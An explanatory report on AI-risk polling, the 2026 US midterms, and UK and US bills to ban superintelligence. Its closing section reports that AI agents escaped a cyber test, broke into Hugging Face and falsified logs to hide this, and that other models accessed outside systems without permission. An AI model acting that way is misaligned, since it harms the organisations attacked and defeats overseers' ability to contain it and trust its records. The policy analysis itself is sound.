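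Other groups have asked more leading questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, which is surprisingly low for a question that asked only whether something could happen and gave frightening examples.

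Polls that no campaign sponsored found similar support for caution. The polling company Verasight paid for its own survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported that 67% favored a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. FLI's sponsorship therefore can't fully explain the result of its own poll. But Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed", without mentioning that other experts disagree, which probably raised support for the pause.

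Campaigners and skeptics can accurately draw different conclusions from the same survey, depending on which answers they combine. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 21% of US adults were extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, 20% were very concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned. In total, 69% were at least somewhat concerned, but only 41% were very or extremely concerned.

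### Whether opinion moved after the campaigns

The best evidence of change in public opinion comes from polls that repeat a question word for word. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in August 2023 and was 50% in June 2025.

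The jump therefore came before MIRI changed its strategy and before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers. The three public warnings of 2023 may have contributed to it, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached the public in the same months, and their effects can't be separated using a national trend. Pew's measure hardly changed over the next two years, as the new campaigns got under way. This suggests that the campaigns were appealing to a caution that already existed. It is only a weak criticism of ControlAI, which was mainly trying to persuade legislators.

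The public's unease about AI is broad. Pew's question about daily life could cover anything from chatbots to hiring software. Wiblin described three Pew reports, based on surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts, in which the public was far more pessimistic than the experts about what AI would do for them. In an April 2025 Pew report cited by FLI, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, though someone could answer that way because they distrust how a company handles their data, without having any view about superintelligence.

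The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found trends similar to those in its 2022 survey. It surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, finishing six days before the Statement launched, and found mixed views about AI's risks and benefits. AI was still not a polarized issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. This is encouraging for campaigners, some of whom had feared in 2024 that blunt talk would split opinion along party lines.

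Support for a pause was not new either. After FLI's open letter in 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans, depending on the wording, would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. Verasight found slightly higher support, 67%, two years later, but it asked a different question, which could easily explain the difference.

Public response in the year after the Statement is less clear. According to Android Central, most respondents in a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, taken from 23 to 27 October 2025, expected AI to surpass human abilities and thought it might destroy humanity one day. Because this was a single poll taken just after the Statement, it can't show that the Statement changed public opinion. The following March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

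In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). After the November elections, Wiblin cited polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Democrats and Republicans gave roughly the same answers about AI.

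Concern may well have risen during 2026, but many things besides the campaigns could explain it. That July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin thinks these two events did the most to build support in Congress for action. He was judging Congress, but voters read the same news. None of these polls repeated a question about superintelligence before and after the Statement, so they can't show what effect the Statement had.

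### Experiments on the effects of messages

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. This let them isolate the effect of the headlines by comparing the groups' concerns.

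Researchers tested a common complaint against campaigners, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. Participants worried much more about current harms than about catastrophe throughout.

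The result only partly answers Harrison Dupré's criticism of the Statement. She objected to what FLI had left out, and legislators could still spend the year on superintelligence even if readers remain concerned about deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing future AI can make well-documented present harms less visible.

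Another version of the complaint is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that the hype then draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this argument but gives reason to doubt the first claim, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and would also explain the concern about existential risk. That seems right about the boom after 2022, but it does not address the older charge that warnings reached the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI before there was any product to invest in.

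Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about current harms and benefits, so they did not test whether telling people that superintelligence would be uncontrollable weakens support for a race. To learn what campaigners most need to know, a researcher would have to tell one group that nobody could control superintelligence, another that the first country to build it would gain decisive power, and a third both. The researcher would then ask everyone whether their own country should stop, and whether it should stop if China continued. The third group would be the most informative, because a real audience hears both messages, and FLI's ratings suggest that many people would accept both.

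Similar comparisons with messages about jobs or children would help settle the argument between Duleba and her critics over coalitions. A message about children might increase support for regulation in general but not for a ban on superintelligence, so studies would need to measure the two separately.

Neither the polls nor Hoes and Gilardi's results cover the officials, investors and developers who decide whether to race, and even a perfect experiment on the public would leave them out. A voter who reads that superintelligence could kill everyone may want it stopped, but an investor might take the same sentence as a sign of how powerful the product will be. Some of the lawmakers García Martínez briefed suspected companies of counting on this reaction. An engineer might respond by joining whichever laboratory seems most careful.

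ControlAI could have tested at least the first group. For example, it could have randomly assigned lawmakers to hear first about either loss of control or national security, then compared signature rates to see which opening worked better.

### How much voters cared in November 2026

People give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a ban, so majority support may not put much pressure on politicians. The American elections of 3 November 2026 gave a better indication of how much people cared, although poll results depend heavily on how pollsters asked.

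| Poll | What voters had to do | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% |
| J.L. Partners, election day | Choose one issue | No more than 9% |
| AP-NORC, October | Name all the most important issues | 35% |
| Gallup, October | Rate data-center construction as a voting issue | 30% "extremely important" |
| NBC exit poll | Rate AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

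The lowest figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm whose founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The highest comes from NBC, which found that 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

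Both can be true, because a voter who has to choose one issue will usually choose the cost of living but can still say that data centers mattered when a pollster asks about them separately. Asking about each issue separately makes almost anything look important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but about nine in ten said the same of corruption and the cost of living. NBC's question also combined AI with data centers, so it can't show how many people were thinking about the technology and how many about their electricity bills.

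Other issues came ahead of AI in every ranking. In the AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, 85% named the economy among their most important issues, against 35% for AI. J.L. Partners found that 33% of voters chose the cost of living or the economy, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Wiblin estimated that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" most significant driver of the backlash against Republicans, which is compatible with the AP-NORC figure but hard to reconcile with Cygnal's.

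Voters who did not base their vote on AI still wanted politicians to act on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator could reasonably conclude that supporting strict rules would be popular and that failing to pass them would lose few votes. This leaves campaigners in a weak position, because a company that would lose its main product under a ban cares far more about the outcome than the average voter does.

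### The ballot measures on data centers

Voters also decided 41 local ballot contests that affected data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five complete bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and various other restrictions among the 27 measures that passed. Voters rejected 13 proposals that favored data centers. Opponents of development lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for certain developments.

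The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) called these contests the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot, but none of them concerned superintelligence. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, Bonatesta reported that voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres or exceeds set limits on electricity and water use. Those rules address a development's local effects and would apply equally to a data center that streams films.

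Ohio had more of these measures than any other state, and its voters gave mostly local reasons. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), reporter Isabel Nissley said people feared higher power bills and disliked the noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. The town of Sunbury passed a ban with 79% of the vote. Opposition there crossed party lines, as it did nationally.

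Worry about AI was also part of the opposition to data centers. CBS News found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data center in their community. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", and from young union members in Michigan who were afraid for their careers.

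That feeling of losing control differs from the loss of control MIRI warns about, though a campaigner could probably connect the two. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought public warnings from AI executives about lost jobs and other risks had added to voters' anxiety. If he is right, the companies may have helped the campaigners.

Local bans would do very little to stop superintelligence. They leave existing data centers running, and a company that can't build in Trenton or Sunbury can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute, which opposes a national ban, pointed to Google's newly announced $15 billion expansion of data centers in Malaysia.

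## Bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States in 2026

In September 2026, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills that would make developing superintelligence a crime. Neither was likely to pass that year. Lawmakers drafting a criminal law had to decide exactly what to prohibit, which campaigners had been able to leave open when they called for a ban.

### The debates in the House of Lords

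British ministers had not promised a law against superintelligence. In a written answer of December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously".

On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax raised the risks of superintelligence in a House of Lords debate he had secured. Borrowing a line from W. B. Yeats, he asked ministers for "conviction and passionate intensity" in protecting humanity from superintelligence, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He mentioned extinction among the risks and feared that the government might have only about five years to act. The next speaker, the Conservative Lord Colgrain, began with AI's potential as a driving force for the country.

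Three weeks later, Lord Hunt led a debate on an international moratorium, with ControlAI's support. One peer cited the Warnock committee, which considered in vitro fertilization in the 1980s (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long, and its work helped set a global standard. This is an attractive precedent for banning something that does not yet exist, but supporters of an AI race think a country that ignored a ban on superintelligence would gain power over its neighbors, which ignoring the embryo limit would not have done.

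Giving the government's position on 3 February, Lord Leong said ministers would "legislate where necessary", but carefully, without stifling innovation and while keeping Britain globally competitive (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). By July, the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill", which it hoped would help the country benefit from AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On safety, the minister pointed to the work of the government's AI Security Institute.

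In the Commons, supporters of ControlAI's campaign also proposed adding a new clause, NC12, to an existing bill. It can be easier to get a vote on an amendment than on a new bill, because the bill being amended already has time in Parliament. But a government with a majority can still defeat the amendment.

### Alex Sobel's bill and the letter to the Prime Minister

ControlAI then wrote its own complete bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Labour MP Alex Sobel would propose it the next day. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favor of a new law. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion after a ministerial statement on online safety and before the government's Health Bill.

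This procedure is a good way to get attention, but the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them.

Sobel made his case in an article for PoliticsHome, a British political news site. He called superintelligence a national security threat, as ControlAI's statement does, but explained the threat more clearly, writing that the longer governments delayed international talks, the greater the risk that people could not control AI. He wanted Britain to make AI safety part of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

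On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, 2026). The former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Labour's John McDonnell both signed. The signatories asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement through the G20 and to build "a coalition of the willing" against the threat.

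This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's list of more than 125 lawmakers, who signed a statement asking only for binding regulation. By May, 93 of the lawmakers on that list were members of the UK Parliament. If nearly all the letter's signers were among those 93, about three-quarters of the campaign's supporters in Parliament were ready to ask for a ban. The letter's signers made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

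The government said the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the stage at which MPs consider a bill's general principles, for Friday 13 November. MPs usually have time to debate only the first few bills listed for such a Friday, and a single member can block the others by shouting "object". The bill had no realistic chance of getting past this stage because ministers opposed it.

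### What ControlAI's draft would forbid

The May 2026 version of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not compare the system to human intelligence.

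Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system in Britain would commit a crime. Developers could not defend themselves by proving that they meant well or had followed a voluntary safety code. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the British government could not build a superintelligence either. This matters if the aim is to end a race, because a law that stopped only private companies would still allow a national project.

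The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor:

- Resources are measurable inputs, such as computing power. The government could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers, and every supplier would have to report suspected crimes.
- Skills are abilities that suggest an AI is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft lists breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. An AI has one of these skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
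- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The only one the draft specifies is automated AI research.

Developers would have to take precautions against improving the listed skills, such as filtering their training data and not rewarding a model for behavior that makes it a better hacker. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution was supposed to reduce the risk, and review that explanation at least every six months. This requirement is sensible because officials might otherwise impose whatever rules sounded cautious.

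A person who developed or ran a superintelligence, or who intentionally tried to automate AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. ControlAI made some drafting mistakes. For instance, the penalty for failing to take precautions refers to a subsection that only requires the minister to review an assessment. A parliamentary lawyer could easily correct that error.

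The draft also includes an emergency shutdown power. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that a system's precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, he or she could order the developer to stop work on the system or restrict its use, even if the developer had broken no law. The order could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Anyone who ignored it could go to prison for up to two years.

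The draft bill's shutdown power comes close to the off switch that MIRI asked for in 2024, but only in one country. The bill's offenses apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, so a minister could probably stop a project at Google DeepMind in London but not one in Texas. The power is no more likely to become law than the rest of the bill, which the government declined to support.

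To address foreign projects, ControlAI's draft bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year, though British law can't compel the United States or China to agree to anything. British officials would also have to plan for another country building a superintelligence and rehearse the plan every six months.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

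A ban in the United States would matter far more to the race than one in Britain. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

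In statements from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders said he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control" and objected to leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar said that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". They also cited that summer's security incidents, in which AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers.

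The ban would be permanent. Unlike FLI and MIRI, Sanders and Casar set no condition for lifting it, although a later Congress could repeal it.

They would also pause the development of advanced AI short of superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. This threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement and a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year.

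During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covered, or deploy any they had not yet released. As The Standard describes it, this could stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. The pause would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who disliked the law and left posts in the department empty could therefore prolong the pause, even while wanting AI to develop faster.

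After the pause, developers would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. The department would also watch for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law, in some cases through recklessness, could go to prison for up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* described a "corporate death penalty," meaning the government could force companies to dissolve.

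Several people who work on AI endorsed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds less permanent than what Sanders and Casar proposed.

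Congress sent the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree even on much milder AI laws. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### The two definitions applied to a current model

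The American bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar in early September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By late September, news reports described the threshold as AI that surpassed human abilities. The change matters because AI that only matches humans is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the original wording, a prosecutor might have cited his statement as evidence that the ban covered Astra.

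The bill would also cover AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it were worse than people at many other things. The British definition resembles this part but has a lower threshold, since a system could defeat a country's police without being able to disempower humanity.

One way to see what each text would do is to apply it to a hypothetical leading model of late 2026, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The model can break into some computer systems by itself, as OpenAI's models did that July, and can do a good deal of AI research. It still makes mistakes that a specialist would not, and it could not overthrow a government. Its developer has already released it to the public.

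| Question | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a superintelligence? | Probably not | Probably not, but it depends on which humans it must surpass |
| Does it have a precursor trait? | Yes, hacking | Yes, hacking and automating AI research |
| Can the developer keep it running? | Yes, but not to automate AI research | Apparently not |
| Can the developer train it further? | Yes, but not to improve its precursor skills | Not during the pause |
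| What is the longest prison sentence? | Life | 20 years |

The model is probably not a superintelligence under the British draft, because breaking into a company is very different from defeating the state. But the draft includes systems that "circumvent" the authorities, which a gang of human hackers can do. An AI that could disable hospitals across the country while evading the police might therefore count, even if it were mediocre at most other work. The draft also leaves unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one.

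Whether the model counts as superintelligence under the American bill depends on whom it must outperform. It may already do better than an average adult in most academic subjects, but it does not beat the best specialist in each. The usual definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring AI to outperform all humans. If the bill does not say whether it means average people or experts, a court will have to decide, possibly after a company has spent billions of dollars on a model.

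The definitions also differ on a system that surpassed humans in most fields but could not threaten the authorities, which would be illegal only in America. MIRI would doubt that such a system could exist, because it expects anything that intelligent to find ways to get power. If MIRI is right, the two definitions cover much the same systems at the highest levels of ability, and differ mainly on AI that people might build over the next few years.

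For those systems, the rules on precursors matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Under the British draft, a developer could still offer such a model to the public. It would commit a crime if it deliberately made the model better at hacking, and would face some legal risk if the model got better at hacking by accident. The draft presumes a substantial risk in that case, so the developer's defense would depend largely on whether it had considered the risk and acted reasonably. General training often improves many skills at once, so most developers of advanced models would face this legal risk.

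Some of the precursor skills in the British draft are also very broad. Its examples of high-risk technology include vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every car. An AI that could earn enough money on its own to rent some servers might count as having the financial skill. Ministers could narrow these terms in regulations, but a company would have to trust them to do it.

### Reason's objection and the sponsors' position

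The American bill is even stricter about precursors. Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that it would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. As he reads it, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

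Schlangen's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar. When they introduced it, they said that today's models could get around restrictions to hack into computers and could "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. If their description is accurate, the ban would apply at once, before superintelligence exists.

Schlangen also mentioned a recent estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen conceded that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers any capacity to "automate" research, with no qualifier, so a tool that automated a small part of the work might be illegal.

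Schlangen is right that this wording is too broad for a criminal law, particularly one that can send people to prison for recklessness. "Could lead to" might describe almost any useful advance in AI. His complaint that the bill punishes what systems could do, rather than harm they have done, is weaker. Governments ban private possession of nerve gas whether or not the owner has released it. If nobody could recover from the harm superintelligence caused, a law that applied only after the harm would be useless.

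The sponsors don't really deny that they want to restrict current AI. Casar said in September that companies had built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should immediately ban such systems. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown, which suggests that companies could repair some models instead of destroying them. But it is hard to see how a company could repair a model that it was illegal to possess, so the sponsors would need to write a clear exception.

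By November Casar was also promoting a narrower law. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would be an important priority. He thought it might even win some Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he referred to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. Schlangen pointed out that that bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

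ControlAI's definition of automated AI research would be a better starting point for Casar. It covers research in which an AI acts with "material autonomy" in choosing goals or methods without a person's approval at each important stage. This would usually exclude a programmer who uses AI to write code, but include a company that lets AI choose and run its experiments. Inspectors would still have trouble telling whether a person had considered a plan or just clicked a button to approve it.

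Opponents also say that a pause would make the United States less competitive. Even Scher and colleagues, who favor a halt, think that a Chinese company might soon catch up if America paused alone. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to pursue international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere, but their domestic pause would take effect even if China did not pause. Someone who believes that nobody could control superintelligence might accept pausing alone, but the pause would also stop work on systems that people probably could control, which have military and commercial uses.

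### What the November elections changed

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Democratic committee chairs will therefore be able to give the ban a hearing, which Republican chairs could have refused. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the ban's original supporters, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1".

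Passing a law will be much harder. Senators can usually block a bill unless 60 of them vote to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry down. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for the ban, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw openings for bipartisan bills but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

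The Democrats do not agree on a plan either. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described many competing proposals in the weeks before the election. Some Democrats also feared that Republicans would rush through a bill before the new Congress met. After the election, Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their own committees' influence.

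The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should include. That week Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep expanding a technology that leading experts said people could not control. A new group called Irreplaceable also began a campaign of more than $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But most of the leading proposals in Congress would regulate advanced AI without banning superintelligence.

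### The rival bills

In July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend their systems or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His support shows how easily people can agree on the idea, as Duleba expected in 2024. But this kind of kill switch stops an existing system, whereas MIRI's off switch would stop companies from building it.

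The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise between the parties. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft covering many kinds of AI policy. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to address catastrophic risks. It would require outside reviews of frontier developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

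By December Trahan had revised the bill and Obernolte no longer formally supported it, although the two were still talking. Two stronger proposals appeared the same week: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

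| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR | Independent organizations | A license before release |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | A pause, approval before deployment and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

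Hashim and colleagues considered SAFE AI the strongest of the three. The bill would have evaluators test a model before its developer used it, even internally, which matters because a dangerous system could escape or speed up research before the public saw it. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. Support from Maloy, a Republican, made it the only bipartisan bill of the three.

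SAFE AI would also let the regulator limit the growth of a model's capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of research. Hashim and colleagues called it the first bill to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. That seems unfair to Sanders and Casar, whose bill already included a pause and a ban on systems that could automate AI research. But SAFE AI lets officials set limits instead of banning every such system, which avoids much of Schlangen's objection.

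Most of SAFE AI would not apply for 18 months, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the full rules would take effect in the second half of 2028. Hashim and colleagues called this a very long wait, given how fast AI was advancing. A ban could also take a long time to work properly, but the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would stop companies from using the delay to build more powerful models.

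None of these three bills adopts the campaigners' central claim that nobody could control superintelligence. Each would let a company build more powerful systems with the regulator's approval, and the regulator might eventually approve a superintelligence that had passed every test. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could safely run such tests. A legislator who thinks control is difficult but possible could reasonably choose SAFE AI, but one who thinks it is impossible should prefer the ban, or at least want SAFE AI's regulator to set a limit below superintelligence.

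The rival bills had still moved much closer to what the campaigners wanted. The main bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state rules on building AI models, but in December none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. The campaigners may have contributed to this, and a proposal for a permanent ban may have made licensing look moderate. But Congress had also seen AI systems attack real companies and heard industry leaders ask for a slower pace, so the campaigns' influence can't be judged from the bills alone. Casar's skinny bill and SAFE AI now overlap on automated research, which is probably the part of the Sanders and Casar plan with the best chance of attracting Republican votes in 2027.

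## How companies and governments responded, and whether the race slowed

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, so any slowdown had to come from the companies or from the Trump administration. There was little sign of a slowdown until the summer of 2026. Then AI agents broke into an outside company. OpenAI and later Anthropic interrupted the training of new models, and their chief executives said the whole industry should slow down. Campaigners had been asking for more than this for two years, but that doesn't mean they caused it.

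### Racing up to the summer of 2026

In mid-2025, Meta founded Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang to lead it. Three months earlier, Wang had co-written a warning that any attempt to monopolize superintelligence would provoke sabotage. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed candidates who wanted strict rules for AI.

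Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The same reasoning applies in the two-country game, where a country that stops alone does not protect anyone from the AI its rival builds.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also planned to spend more, with capital investments of about $725 billion for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. They made these plans before the July incidents. Much of the money probably pays for data centers that run existing products, so the spending is a better measure of confidence in AI than of any race to superintelligence.

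The American government treated advanced AI as a strategic asset, though not consistently. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But in December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. These approvals suggest that the administration did not expect the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power, and that its idea of winning had at least as much to do with exports as with building superintelligence first.

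### The July incidents and the training pauses

In July, AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped a test of their cyber abilities and broke into Hugging Face. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic later reported four cases of its models accessing other organizations' systems without permission during evaluations, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

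These incidents gave campaigners the kind of frightening demonstration that MIRI had decided in 2024 not to build. Systems far short of superintelligence had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, and their makers had failed to contain them. But the incidents also support the view that AI will improve gradually and that engineers will learn to control stronger systems by studying the failures of weaker ones. The failure did little economic damage, and the company studied it and tightened its security.

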